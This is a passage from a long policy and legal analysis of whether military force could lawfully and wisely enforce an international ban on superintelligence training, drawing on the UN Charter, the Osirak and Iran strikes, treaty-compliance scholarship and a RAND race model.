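The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran fired at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, and it disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, attacked Israel within days. The attacks on Amazon's data centers were part of this response.

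The attackers' aims probably explain much of the difference. In June 2025 Iran's leaders could expect to survive if the American bombing stopped, so a symbolic response made sense. In 2026 they were fighting for the survival of their government and had less reason to hold back. They had also seen that restraint in 2025 did not prevent another attack. MIRI's drafts forbid using a strike to change a government, and Iran's behavior suggests that this rule would help contain a war if the target believed the attackers would follow it. But after 2026, a government under attack might reasonably assume that a strike on one facility would be followed by more.

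Iran had no nuclear weapons in either conflict, so neither shows what a nuclear power would do. Unlike China and Russia, Iran also had no way to do comparable damage to the American mainland.

### Whether a strike is worth the risk of war

An enforcer has to compare the danger it would remove with the danger it would create. The earlier calculation about Yudkowsky's proposal did this by counting deaths. In a more general version, let *r* be the chance that the project would end in catastrophe, *k* the share of that risk a strike would remove, *e* the chance that the strike would cause a major war, and *w* the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of the catastrophe. The strike is worth its war risk when

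*k* × *r* > *e* × *w*.

Suppose a strike would remove half of the risk and a major war would do 30 percent as much harm as the catastrophe, so *k* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.3. If *r* is 10 percent, the strike is worthwhile if the chance of war is below about 17 percent. If *r* is 1 percent, the chance of war must be under 2 percent. The limits are much lower if the developer can easily rebuild or someone else is likely to build the same thing, because the strike then removes less of the risk.

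| Chance of catastrophe, *r* | Highest acceptable chance of war if *k* = 0.5 | If *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Any | 30% |
| 10% | 17% | 3% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If a strike on a nuclear power carried a one-in-three chance of major war, *r* would have to exceed 20 percent to justify the strike, even with *k* at 0.5. A strike on Arden might carry a much lower risk of war, but *r* would probably be lower too, because Arden has so few chips.

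The model leaves out several things that could reverse the answer. One is the chance that the enforcer strikes the wrong site. In the earlier example, only about 15 percent of flagged sites were breaking the ban. If the 10 percent figure for *r* applies only to sites that are breaking the ban, the highest acceptable chance of war from striking a flagged site falls from 17 percent to 2.5 percent.

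The calculation also compares a strike with doing nothing. If sanctions and export controls could remove 30 percent of the risk without a war, a strike that removed 50 percent would remove only 20 points more, and the highest acceptable chance of war would be about 7 percent. More than one strike may also be needed. If each of five strikes carried a 5 percent chance of war, the combined chance would be about 23 percent, which is too high if all five are needed to remove half of the risk.

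The inequality leaves out the people the strike itself would kill and the damage from a smaller war like the one with Iran. A war could also increase the danger from AI. If it ended the ban, governments that had been holding back might race to build superintelligence for their own defense, and *k* could be negative.

Other omitted factors favor the strike. It might discourage future violators. Allowing a rival to finish could also lead to war, in which case *e* should include only the risk that the strike adds. Someone who cares about future generations will also set *w* far below 0.3.

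Much of the dispute is over *r*. For a project close to building superintelligence, Yudkowsky would use the first row of the table, while the many experts who put the danger from AI at around 10 percent would use the second row or a lower one. Fearon warns that if analysts imagine AI with any ability the laws of physics permit, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. He gives this as a reason to start with what AI probably could not do. Yudkowsky would say that superintelligence doesn't need unlimited abilities to kill everyone, so Fearon's limits are little reassurance.

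The target's estimate of *r* also matters, because it affects *e*. A government that agreed with the enforcer about the danger would probably not have started the project, or would stop when shown the evidence. A government that carries on probably puts *r* near zero, so it will see the strike as an unprovoked attack on its industry and be more likely to respond with war.

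## Whether force would be lawful and legitimate

In most of the cases likely to arise under a ban, a military strike on a foreign data center would be illegal, and the target government would almost certainly say so. Illegality might not stop a determined enforcer, but allies may refuse the use of their bases and airspace, and the target would gain a legal right to fight back in self-defense.

### What the UN Charter allows

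Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the organization's 193 members to use or threaten force against one another. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a threat is illegal whenever carrying it out would be illegal. A standing threat to bomb any data center that breaks the ban could therefore violate the Charter even if no attack took place. The court declined to rule on nuclear deterrence, and the nuclear powers still practice it.

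The milder steps on an escalation ladder are easier to defend. International law has no general rule against spying. But sabotage can count as a use of force. Most lawyers would treat a cyberattack that physically destroyed a hall full of chips as one, just like a bomb that did the same damage. It is less clear whether malicious code that only corrupts a training run would qualify.

The UN Charter's ban on force has two exceptions. One is Article 51, which preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs." In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and that the only limits on a state's armaments are those it has accepted. If a state may build an army that frightens its neighbors, it is hard to see how training an AI model could by itself be an armed attack.

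The other exception is authorization by the UN Security Council under Chapter VII of the Charter. The council must first find a threat to peace, and can then order sanctions or approve force. It does not have to wait for an attack, so it can approve preventive force that no state could lawfully use on its own. In 1992 its members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, and they could say the same of superintelligence.

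Security Council approval takes nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. If all five had joined the ban, the council could lawfully authorize a strike on Arden, the invented country with 20,000 smuggled chips. It could not authorize one on the United States or China without the target's consent. A vote by the Executive Council in the book's draft treaty, where no member has a veto, would not replace Security Council approval. When a veto blocks the Security Council, the UN General Assembly can recommend action, but most lawyers doubt that a recommendation could make an otherwise illegal attack legal.

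### The Caroline test

In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York and seized the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. They set it on fire and sent it toward the falls, and at least one American died. Britain called this self-defense. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." The force also could not exceed what that need required. Britain accepted the standard but insisted that the raid had met it.

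Lawyers still use Webster's words to decide when a state may strike before it is attacked. Some hold that Article 51 abolished any such right, because it allows self-defense only if an attack occurs. Many others accept self-defense against an imminent attack. In 2004 a panel of senior diplomats and officials advising UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan also accepted it, but rejected unilateral force against more distant dangers. The panel reasoned that allowing one state to act alone "is to allow all," so it advised states with good evidence of a more distant danger to take it to the Security Council.

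The test works badly for superintelligence, as three situations show.

| Situation | Case for self-defense | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Arden trains a model on its smuggled chips | The run breaks the ban's limit | Arden is not planning to attack anyone, and sanctions may still work |
| A great power starts an intelligence recursion | Its rivals may soon be unable to resist it | It may never decide to attack |
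| A state with superintelligence prepares to disable its rivals' nuclear forces | An attack is about to happen | The AI may already be able to defeat a strike |

The law clearly permits force only in the last case, where force is least likely to work. Some lawyers would fix this by asking whether a state has reached its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is far off. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed principles for self-defense against armed groups, under which a state would weigh the likelihood and scale of an attack and whether it will have another opportunity to prevent it. This approach helps justify force in the second case, since a recursion might be the last point at which anyone could intervene, but it still assumes that somebody is planning an attack.

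Yudkowsky fears an AI that nobody controls, so there may be no attacker. The nearest legal doctrine is necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off its oil. The UN's International Law Commission later cited this as an example of necessity. But the tanker's owner had abandoned it and nobody was aboard, whereas a data center has staff and stands on another state's territory. Necessity also cannot excuse breaking the most basic rules of international law, which lawyers generally consider to include the ban on aggression.

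A 1997 judgment by the International Court of Justice comes closer to Yudkowsky's argument. Hungary had stopped work on a joint dam project on the Danube and claimed ecological necessity. The court accepted that a peril could be imminent even if it was far off, provided it was certain and inevitable. Hungary lost, partly because the dangers it described were too uncertain. Someone who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone could apply this reasoning to a project years from completion, but someone who puts the danger at 10 percent could not.

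### What the Security Council decided about Osirak

Israel defended its 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor by arguing that it was the last chance to act, because bombing the reactor once it was running would spread radiation over Baghdad. Twelve days after the attack, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter. The British representative told the council that there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity," deliberately echoing Webster.

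The resolution also called the attack a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections. Iraq, unlike Israel, was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The council urged Israel to open its facilities to inspection and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. A party to a ban would face the same criticism if it bombed a site that the ban's inspectors were already visiting.

The condemnation had few consequences for Israel. The council imposed no sanctions, and the United States, which voted for the resolution, held up deliveries of fighter aircraft for about two months. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said Washington objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. By that reasoning, a state that had first tried diplomacy and sanctions, as the draft treaty normally requires, might have a better case.

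Governments have since become more tolerant of attacks on nuclear facilities. The Security Council adopted no resolution when Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007. In June 2025, days after Israel attacked Iran, G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and the United States justified its own strikes as collective self-defense. Russia and China condemned the attacks, and many international lawyers judged them illegal because no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. Customary law can change when states act differently and accept the new conduct as lawful, but governments that stayed quiet in 2007 may have been glad that the reactor was gone without accepting the strike as lawful.

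### States that never agreed

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* nevertheless directs much of its text at non-party states. It would require parties to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop dangerous AI development in those states. It argues in a note that a non-party's creation of one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

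Treaty members may refuse to sell chips to an outsider, since states are mostly free to choose their trading partners, but their agreement cannot remove the outsider's right not to be bombed. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, states' duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under other treaties, so a party that struck Arden could not cite the clause on protective actions as its legal authority. It would have to rely directly on the right of self-defense in Article 51. The draft treaty states that self-defense may require preemptive action, but this is only its parties' reading of the Charter. Amending the Charter requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

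The clause has more legal weight between parties, because a state can agree to foreign force on its own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other mass crimes, although it has never done so against a government's will. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can withdraw such consent once aircraft are on their way to attack. If it can, the government could remove the clause's legal basis just when enforcers need it. A state that had left the treaty would have an even stronger legal objection, whatever the draft provides.

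A government can also accept a treaty's limits without joining it. The drafters cite Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

The Security Council could go further and make the ban binding on all states. It did this on a smaller scale in 2004, when Resolution 1540 ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups, whatever treaties those states had signed. Under a similar resolution on superintelligence, Arden would break international law with its first forbidden training run. Force would still need separate approval, but the council would be enforcing a rule that applied to Arden.

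### When a data center is a lawful target

A separate body of law governs how states fight, and it applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. A single missile fired by one state at another is enough to trigger it, so it would cover even an isolated strike on a data center.

Lawyers have had several recent cases to study besides Iran's March attacks on Amazon data centers. Ukraine struck a data center in Russian-occupied Prymorsk in February, according to Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* (2026). The digital rights group SMEX cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By October, Milanovic and Schmitt were examining the justifications Russia and Ukraine had given for attacking each other's data centers, in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*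 (2026).

Attackers may aim only at military objectives. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, explains that an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data center that processes intelligence or runs military AI meets this test, but one that trained a model before the war and now does nothing for the armed forces does not. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian.

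The laws of war protect some data centers that would violate a ban, which is a serious problem for enforcement. A company that trains an illegally large model to write advertisements contributes nothing to military action, so its data center is a civilian object that nobody may attack, even in an otherwise lawful war. The laws of war do not include the draft treaty's presumption that any training run that large aims at superintelligence.

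An enforcer could answer that the data center is more like a weapons factory, because the AI would itself become the weapon. The law allows attacks on an object because of its intended future use. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that this requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use. Speculation is not enough, and neither is the mere possibility that the object could be converted. In the article's example, a warehouse of electronic parts suitable for drones is civilian if the army has not bought the parts or otherwise secured them for drone production.

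By this standard, a government project to build superintelligence for its armed forces could be a lawful target. A private project that might escape its owner's control fits the definition poorly, since no army intends to use it. Political and economic advantages don't count, so an attacker could not justify a strike as a way to force a government to resume negotiations. The attacker would also have to assess each building separately, because evidence about one of a company's data centers would not make the others lawful targets.

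### Hospitals and banks on the same servers

Suppose Arden uses 70 percent of the chips in a data center to train a model for its army and rents out the rest to hospitals and banks. The data center is then a military objective despite its civilian customers. The attacker must still judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

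Governments disagree about what to include in this comparison. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as military, so damage to the hospitals' servers inside it doesn't count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does. On either view, the attacker has to count patients who would foreseeably die because a hospital lost its systems. It doesn't have to count customers who can't reach their bank accounts for a day, because the law disregards inconvenience, unless they would go hungry because they couldn't buy food.

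The military advantage in this comparison could be small. Just Security notes that destroying one copy of data that is stored in several places gains the attacker little. Destroying a training run would likewise gain little if the developer had spare chips and kept recent copies of the model elsewhere. Attackers also rarely know which services a data center hosts, because companies keep that information secure. In the Red Cross's view, if a cyberattack could disable the forbidden run and leave the hospitals' servers working, the attacker would have to use it where feasible.

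The host state also has a duty to take feasible steps to keep civilians away from likely targets. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in wartime. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists unsettled questions in *Clouds of war*, including whether the law requires governments to physically separate civilian and military data centers and whether data itself can be a military target. A ban already has to gather large clusters into monitored facilities, and it could avoid part of the problem by forbidding those facilities to host hospital or banking systems.

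### What international lawyers proposed in 2026

Most of this writing on data centers concerns wars already under way. International lawyers who wrote in 2026 about the danger of advanced AI itself mostly discussed regulation. In September, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama.

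Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that states can constrain the development of such AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. None of these three articles, all published in Just Security, is about military enforcement, though two great powers might need less of it if Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, on the blog Future of Citizenship, does discuss how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI.

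Some lawyers argue that states already have duties concerning AI, even without a new treaty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, makes a case for an international obligation to regulate AI because it threatens human existence. A Just Security piece on AI agents suggests that states arguably have to exercise care over the agents they allow people to develop on their territory. If so, Arden could be breaking international law without having joined a treaty. Its neighbors could demand that it stop and could suspend some of their own obligations to it. They still could not bomb it, because such countermeasures cannot lawfully include force.

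### The ethics of attacking early

Legality doesn't settle whether a strike would be right. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians, without the Security Council's approval. An independent international commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate." Supporters of a ban might hope that a strike to enforce it would be judged the same way.

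The usual moral objection to preventive war is that its victims have not done anything yet. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowed a state to strike first when an enemy clearly intended to injure it and was actively preparing to do so, and when waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel's attack in June 1967 met this standard. He rejected wars fought merely to stop a rival from growing stronger, because such wars punish people for what their government might one day do.

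With an ordinary arms program, somebody still has to decide to attack, and may never do so. But if Yudkowsky is right about uncontrollable AI, finishing the training run is enough to cause disaster, and no later decision could prevent it. The developers would be like a neighbor storing leaking explosives in a shared apartment block. The other residents don't have to wait for an explosion before breaking in, even if the neighbor means no harm.

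That comparison justifies stopping the neighbor, but it gives less support for killing a cleaner who happens to be in the apartment. Technicians, guards and firefighters at a data center may know nothing about what the chips are doing, so a defender of the strike has to argue that their deaths are a lesser evil. The case for warning them first is therefore very strong, even though a warning gives the developer time.

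### Making both sides answer for their decision

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), written after the invasion of Iraq, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that preventive force could be justified, but only within institutions that held governments to account.

Buchanan and Keohane proposed rules meant to discourage both reckless attacks and irresponsible vetoes. A state that wanted to use force would have to present its evidence to the Security Council beforehand and agree to an impartial investigation afterwards. If the investigators found that the danger had not been real, the state would face penalties, such as paying compensation. States that had blocked action could also face penalties if the investigation showed that they had been wrong. If the council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

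The book's draft treaty provides only for a review after a strike and penalties for the attacker, so members who wrongly opposed the strike risk nothing. The reviewers are also governments that have joined the ban, so Arden would have little reason to consider them impartial.

Such a review could hold enforcers to account for their claim that somebody broke the limit on superintelligence, but hardly for their claim that breaking it was dangerous. After 2003, investigators could search Iraq and establish that the weapons did not exist. Investigators in Arden could count the wrecked chips and perhaps recover records of the training run, but they could never find out whether the finished model would have killed everyone. This is a good reason to define violations by chips and training compute, which investigators can measure, and to settle the argument about danger when negotiating the limit.

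### Powerful states as police

The obvious candidates to enforce a ban are the countries that have gone furthest in developing what it would forbid. The United States has already gained much of the benefit of training very large models, and American companies would keep their wealth and expertise under a ban. A poorer country that wanted to start training such models now would be barred from doing so, under threat of military force from countries that had already benefited.

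The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward precedent. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and India, which never joined, has long attacked it as discriminatory. A ban on superintelligence would be fairer in one respect, since the same limits would apply to every country. But power over enforcement would remain unequal, because both draft treaties reserve council seats for great powers.

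An opinion piece published by Singapore Law Watch in 2026 defended the UN's slow-moving dialogue on AI because every country has a seat there, which no club of powerful states or companies can offer. The writer argued that AI governance also concerns countries whose schools, hospitals and labor markets AI will reshape. The argument is even stronger for decisions about bombing. Defenders of a ban can reply that extinction would also kill everyone in the excluded countries, and that a vote of 193 governments could take longer than a training run. But those governments could help set the limits and choose the inspectors long before any emergency.

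### How sure an enforcer should be

Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, cite surveys in which thousands of AI researchers, on average, put the chance of losing control of advanced AI, with extinction or a similarly bad result, at 19 percent. That average need not match any individual's estimate. Some researchers consider the danger negligible, while Yudkowsky considers disaster nearly certain.

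A 10 or 20 percent risk is enormous by ordinary standards, and no regulator would let an airliner fly with that chance of crashing. But it is far below the certainty that most legal systems require before the state may deliberately kill someone. Counting expected deaths does not resolve this conflict. Suppose a strike would certainly kill 20 people and stop a project that might kill all 8 billion. The strike saves lives on average if the project has more than a 1 in 400 million chance of causing extinction. A sufficiently nervous government could believe that almost any large computing project exceeds that threshold, so a rule based on expected deaths alone would permit strikes on almost any of them.

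Germany's Constitutional Court faced a version of this problem in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. It did so mainly because the law treated innocent passengers as objects, but it also noted that the minister would have to decide on uncertain information and might not know, for example, whether the passengers were about to retake the plane.

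A more defensible rule would require stronger evidence as measures become more destructive. A 10 percent danger is ample reason to restrict chip sales and demand inspections, because a mistake would mean losing money and some progress. Bombing a staffed building should require strong evidence about that particular project, including that it could plausibly produce superintelligence. Yudkowsky would object that such evidence may arrive too late. He may be right, but a government that acts on his objection will have to accept killing people over harmless projects.

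### Which side is the aggressor

The argument over mutual assured AI malfunction involves the same disagreement about danger. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that a rival threatening sabotage is only trying to preserve a balance of power.

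Their reply carries moral weight against a government that openly seeks dominance. A country that would permanently lose its independence has a serious grievance, even if no one has attacked it. But Walzer rejected preserving a balance of power as a justification for war, and the Charter doesn't recognize it either. The reply also depends on knowing the rival's intentions. China and the United States could each sincerely describe its own project as defensive and the other's as a bid for dominance, and each would then feel entitled to sabotage the other.

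Fear of being dominated would not justify an attack on Arden, which could not dominate anyone with 20,000 chips. The members of a ban would have to argue instead that Arden was endangering everyone, and that argument would be more convincing if they had stopped their own largest training runs.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as they grasp what superintelligence could do. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Norms may well change in this way. But American companies are ahead in AI, so if governments come to regard a bid for superintelligence as an act of aggression, China will be able to use that argument against the United States first.

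## Whether a ban needs credible force at all

Arguments for backing a ban with force usually combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

- No ban can hold without a military threat.
- A military threat would make a ban hold.
- Force stays in the background of any treaty, whether or not the text mentions it.

If, for example, inspections and chip controls were enough, a ban could hold without a military threat, even though its members would still have armies. A threat could also be necessary and still fail, as many threats have.

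### Help or punishment

Most treaties have no military threat behind them, and scholars disagree about why states keep them. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states tend to comply because they sign treaties that suit them and their officials then follow the rules by routine. They offer this as a useful assumption and doubt that anyone could prove it, since there is no clear way to weigh, for instance, Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

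"On Compliance," by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states usually break treaties because the wording is vague, because they lack money or expertise, or because change takes time. Four years after governments signed the ozone treaty, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries, which needed technical help more than punishment.

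Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which work well enough even if most drivers go a little too fast. They expect stricter standards for security treaties, but even those can survive a serious breach. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a 1972 missile defense treaty prohibited one. The United States complained for years and linked the dispute to future agreements, but it stayed in the treaty. The Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar.

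In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that states avoid treaties they expect to break, so their good record of complying with easy treaties is weak evidence that they would comply with hard ones. They give the example of a school board member who cuts the music budget and finds no more mistakes at concerts than in a district that kept its budget. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

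They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them. Each gains from the deal, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. As the cuts get larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefits. If a country responds to cheating by raising its own tariffs again, doing so for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

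Both sides cite the history of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored it because nobody monitored them. Governments then required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance rose to nearly 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes emphasize that port officials could easily check for the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasize that officials could also detain a ship without them, which would cost the owner about $20,000 a day.

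The tanker rules needed both, and neither involved a navy. In Downs and colleagues' theory, the punishment must be at least as large as the gain from cheating, but it can take any form. Their argument therefore supports enforcing a demanding treaty but doesn't show that the enforcement must be military.

### What kind of treaty a ban would be

A ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to depart extremely far from what they would otherwise do, because it would make the world's richest companies abandon their main project. SALT II, a 1979 agreement on nuclear weapons, required much less. It let the United States and the Soviet Union expand their arsenals by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as they had already planned.

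However, how much the ban changed a government's behavior would depend on what that government believed. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its own citizens would have stopped developing it anyway, while one that expected to keep control of it would be giving up large benefits. The parties would probably include both kinds, and enforcement would have to be strong enough to deter the second.

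Downs and colleagues suggest that a deep treaty might work better if it had few members and excluded states that are likely to cheat. That approach is sensible for a trade agreement, but a ban on superintelligence has to restrain those states too.

The comparison with speed limits suits many smaller breaches, but it fails for a project close to superintelligence. A university with 20 unregistered chips would be violating MIRI's draft without endangering anyone, and an official could help it register them. Governments may also be unaware of a violation. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's nuclear program bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were supposed to be among the best at controlling exports. Arden's government might not know about the 20,000 smuggled chips in its warehouse. If so, other states should begin by telling it and offering to help seize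 the chips.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. Baruch insisted that punishment for violators be guaranteed, with no country able to veto it.

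Baruch had added the punishment to an earlier plan by a group led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Their plan relied on warning. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know and would still have plants on theirs. Acheson thought the punishment clause added nothing, because only a war could punish a great power. He also expected it to put off the Soviets.

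The Soviet Union proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, so nobody had a chance to enforce it or cheat on it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and an arms race followed.

The Soviet Union might have rejected the Baruch Plan even without its punishment clause. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and the plan would have let the United States keep its own bombs until a late stage. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to defend on the second point, because American companies would have to stop along with everyone else.

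Acheson's objection still applies to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which follows Baruch in denying great powers a veto. If China hid a large project, the wording of Article XII would matter much less than whether anyone was prepared to fight China. It would also be harder to rely on warning, as the earlier plan did. A country that seized a nuclear plant would still have needed a long time to build bombs, while one that seized a very large data center could finish a forbidden training run within hours.

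### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on international inspections, export controls and the threat of UN sanctions. American alliances have also helped enforce it. Chayes and Chayes recount that in the 1970s American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese projects to build plants that could have extracted plutonium for bombs. Both depended on the United States for protection, so Washington could make a powerful threat without threatening to attack them.

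Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea all did secret nuclear work while they belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran hid part of its enrichment program. Threats of force did not reliably stop them. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. A deal that year froze the country's plutonium production for eight years, and after it collapsed North Korea built a bomb. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991, though no one had threatened to attack it. Its borders had become safer and its government was preparing to end apartheid.

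The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived the emergence of new nuclear states, though each one has made its neighbors less safe. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states well below what it would otherwise have been, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. A ban on superintelligence would have failed completely if four countries outside it had built superintelligence.

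The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. It also lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site, and the challenge inspections in the book's treaty are modeled on this rule. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that a search would find nothing and embarrass them. If members of a ban were equally reluctant, the 24-hour deadline for letting inspectors in would be useless.

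Syria is the best test of whether a military threat makes a state comply. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but it kept some. Another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in April 2017, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later chlorine killed dozens in Douma, and American, British and French forces struck again. The threat achieved more than years of diplomacy had, but the regime kept using chemical weapons.

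Other governments treated Russia differently. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England in March 2018 and later killed a British woman, Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over the poisoning, but none threatened force against Russia, a nuclear power.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and its members can do little about a suspected violation except consult one another or complain to the Security Council. The Soviet program that violated it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat for more than a decade. Western governments grasped the scale of the program only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

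Of these violations, the Soviet program most resembles secret work on superintelligence. It included smallpox, so an accident could have killed people all over the world, including Soviet citizens, but the danger to themselves did not stop Soviet leaders. Some who worked on the program later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969. Inspections might have corrected that mistake. A threat to bomb Soviet laboratories would hardly have been credible.

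### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that works without force. Downs and colleagues consider it shallow, citing research that found polluters were already prepared to make the cuts. But members agreed to stricter limits over time. A 1985 agreement required no cuts, the protocol required members to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether.

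The members enforced these rules with both trade restrictions and financial help. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the next year's deadline for ending CFC production. Other members limited its CFC exports and paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. Russia's violation slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer, which the other members could easily tolerate. A country that took nearly five extra years to stop working on superintelligence might build it before stopping.

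Treaty bans can therefore hold without a military threat. But every treaty here that took effect survived at least one serious violation, and a ban on superintelligence might not survive any. The record can't show whether a ban that strict would hold, with or without force.

### When restraint pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models when two countries would each choose a cautious path to AGI over a faster, riskier one. The winner gets a payoff *A* and the loser a smaller payoff *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one speeds up, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

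A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If this is greater than *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than *c*, neither country wants to be the first to speed up or the only one holding back.

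Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30 percent, so the advantage of speeding up is worth 16.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One speeds up alone | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 51 for it, 19 for the other |
| Both speed up | 50 each | 35 each |

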